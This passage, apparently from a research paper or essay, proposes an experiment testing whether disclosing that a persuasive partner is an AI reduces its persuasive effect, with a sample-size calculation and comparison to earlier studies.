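A better experiment would recruit people who agreed to talk to a partner that might be a person or a model. Software would assign them to a human persuader, a model that writes long, instant messages, or a model with a human-like persona that makes its case briefly. An active control group would have a neutral chat. Half of the people with each model would learn in advance that it was an AI. Everyone else would guess what their partner was after giving their final opinion, so that the question couldn't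 affect the result. Each person would have only one conversation, which avoids the problem that kept Hackenburg and colleagues from asking participants what they thought their partner was.

This would give a persuasive effect and a d′ for each way of writing. The most useful comparison is how much each model's persuasive effect falls when people are told it is a model. Telling them should make little difference for the model that sends long, instant messages, because most of them would have guessed anyway. If concealment matters, the effect should fall more for the model with the persona.

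Such an experiment would have to be large. Let D be the extra loss for the persona, in points, and s the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for where they started. To have an 80% chance of detecting D, the number of people needed in each of the four groups that talk to a model is roughly

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / D²

The results of Gallegos and colleagues imply that s is about 15.4. Detecting an extra loss of 2 points would then require about 1,860 people per group, or more than 7,400 in total, not counting the human persuaders and the control group. If the loss were as large as the 5.9 points that Ballot and colleagues found, about 215 people per group would be enough.

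Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Boissin and colleagues varied both the label and the style, and found no sign that the two interacted. But they had no human persuaders and relied on participants' comments to identify who suspected an AI. Liu and colleagues had human persuaders and recorded quiz takers' guesses, but did not randomly tell some of them that their partner was an AI. None of these experiments measured the persuasiveness of a model with a persona that had passed a three-party Turing test.
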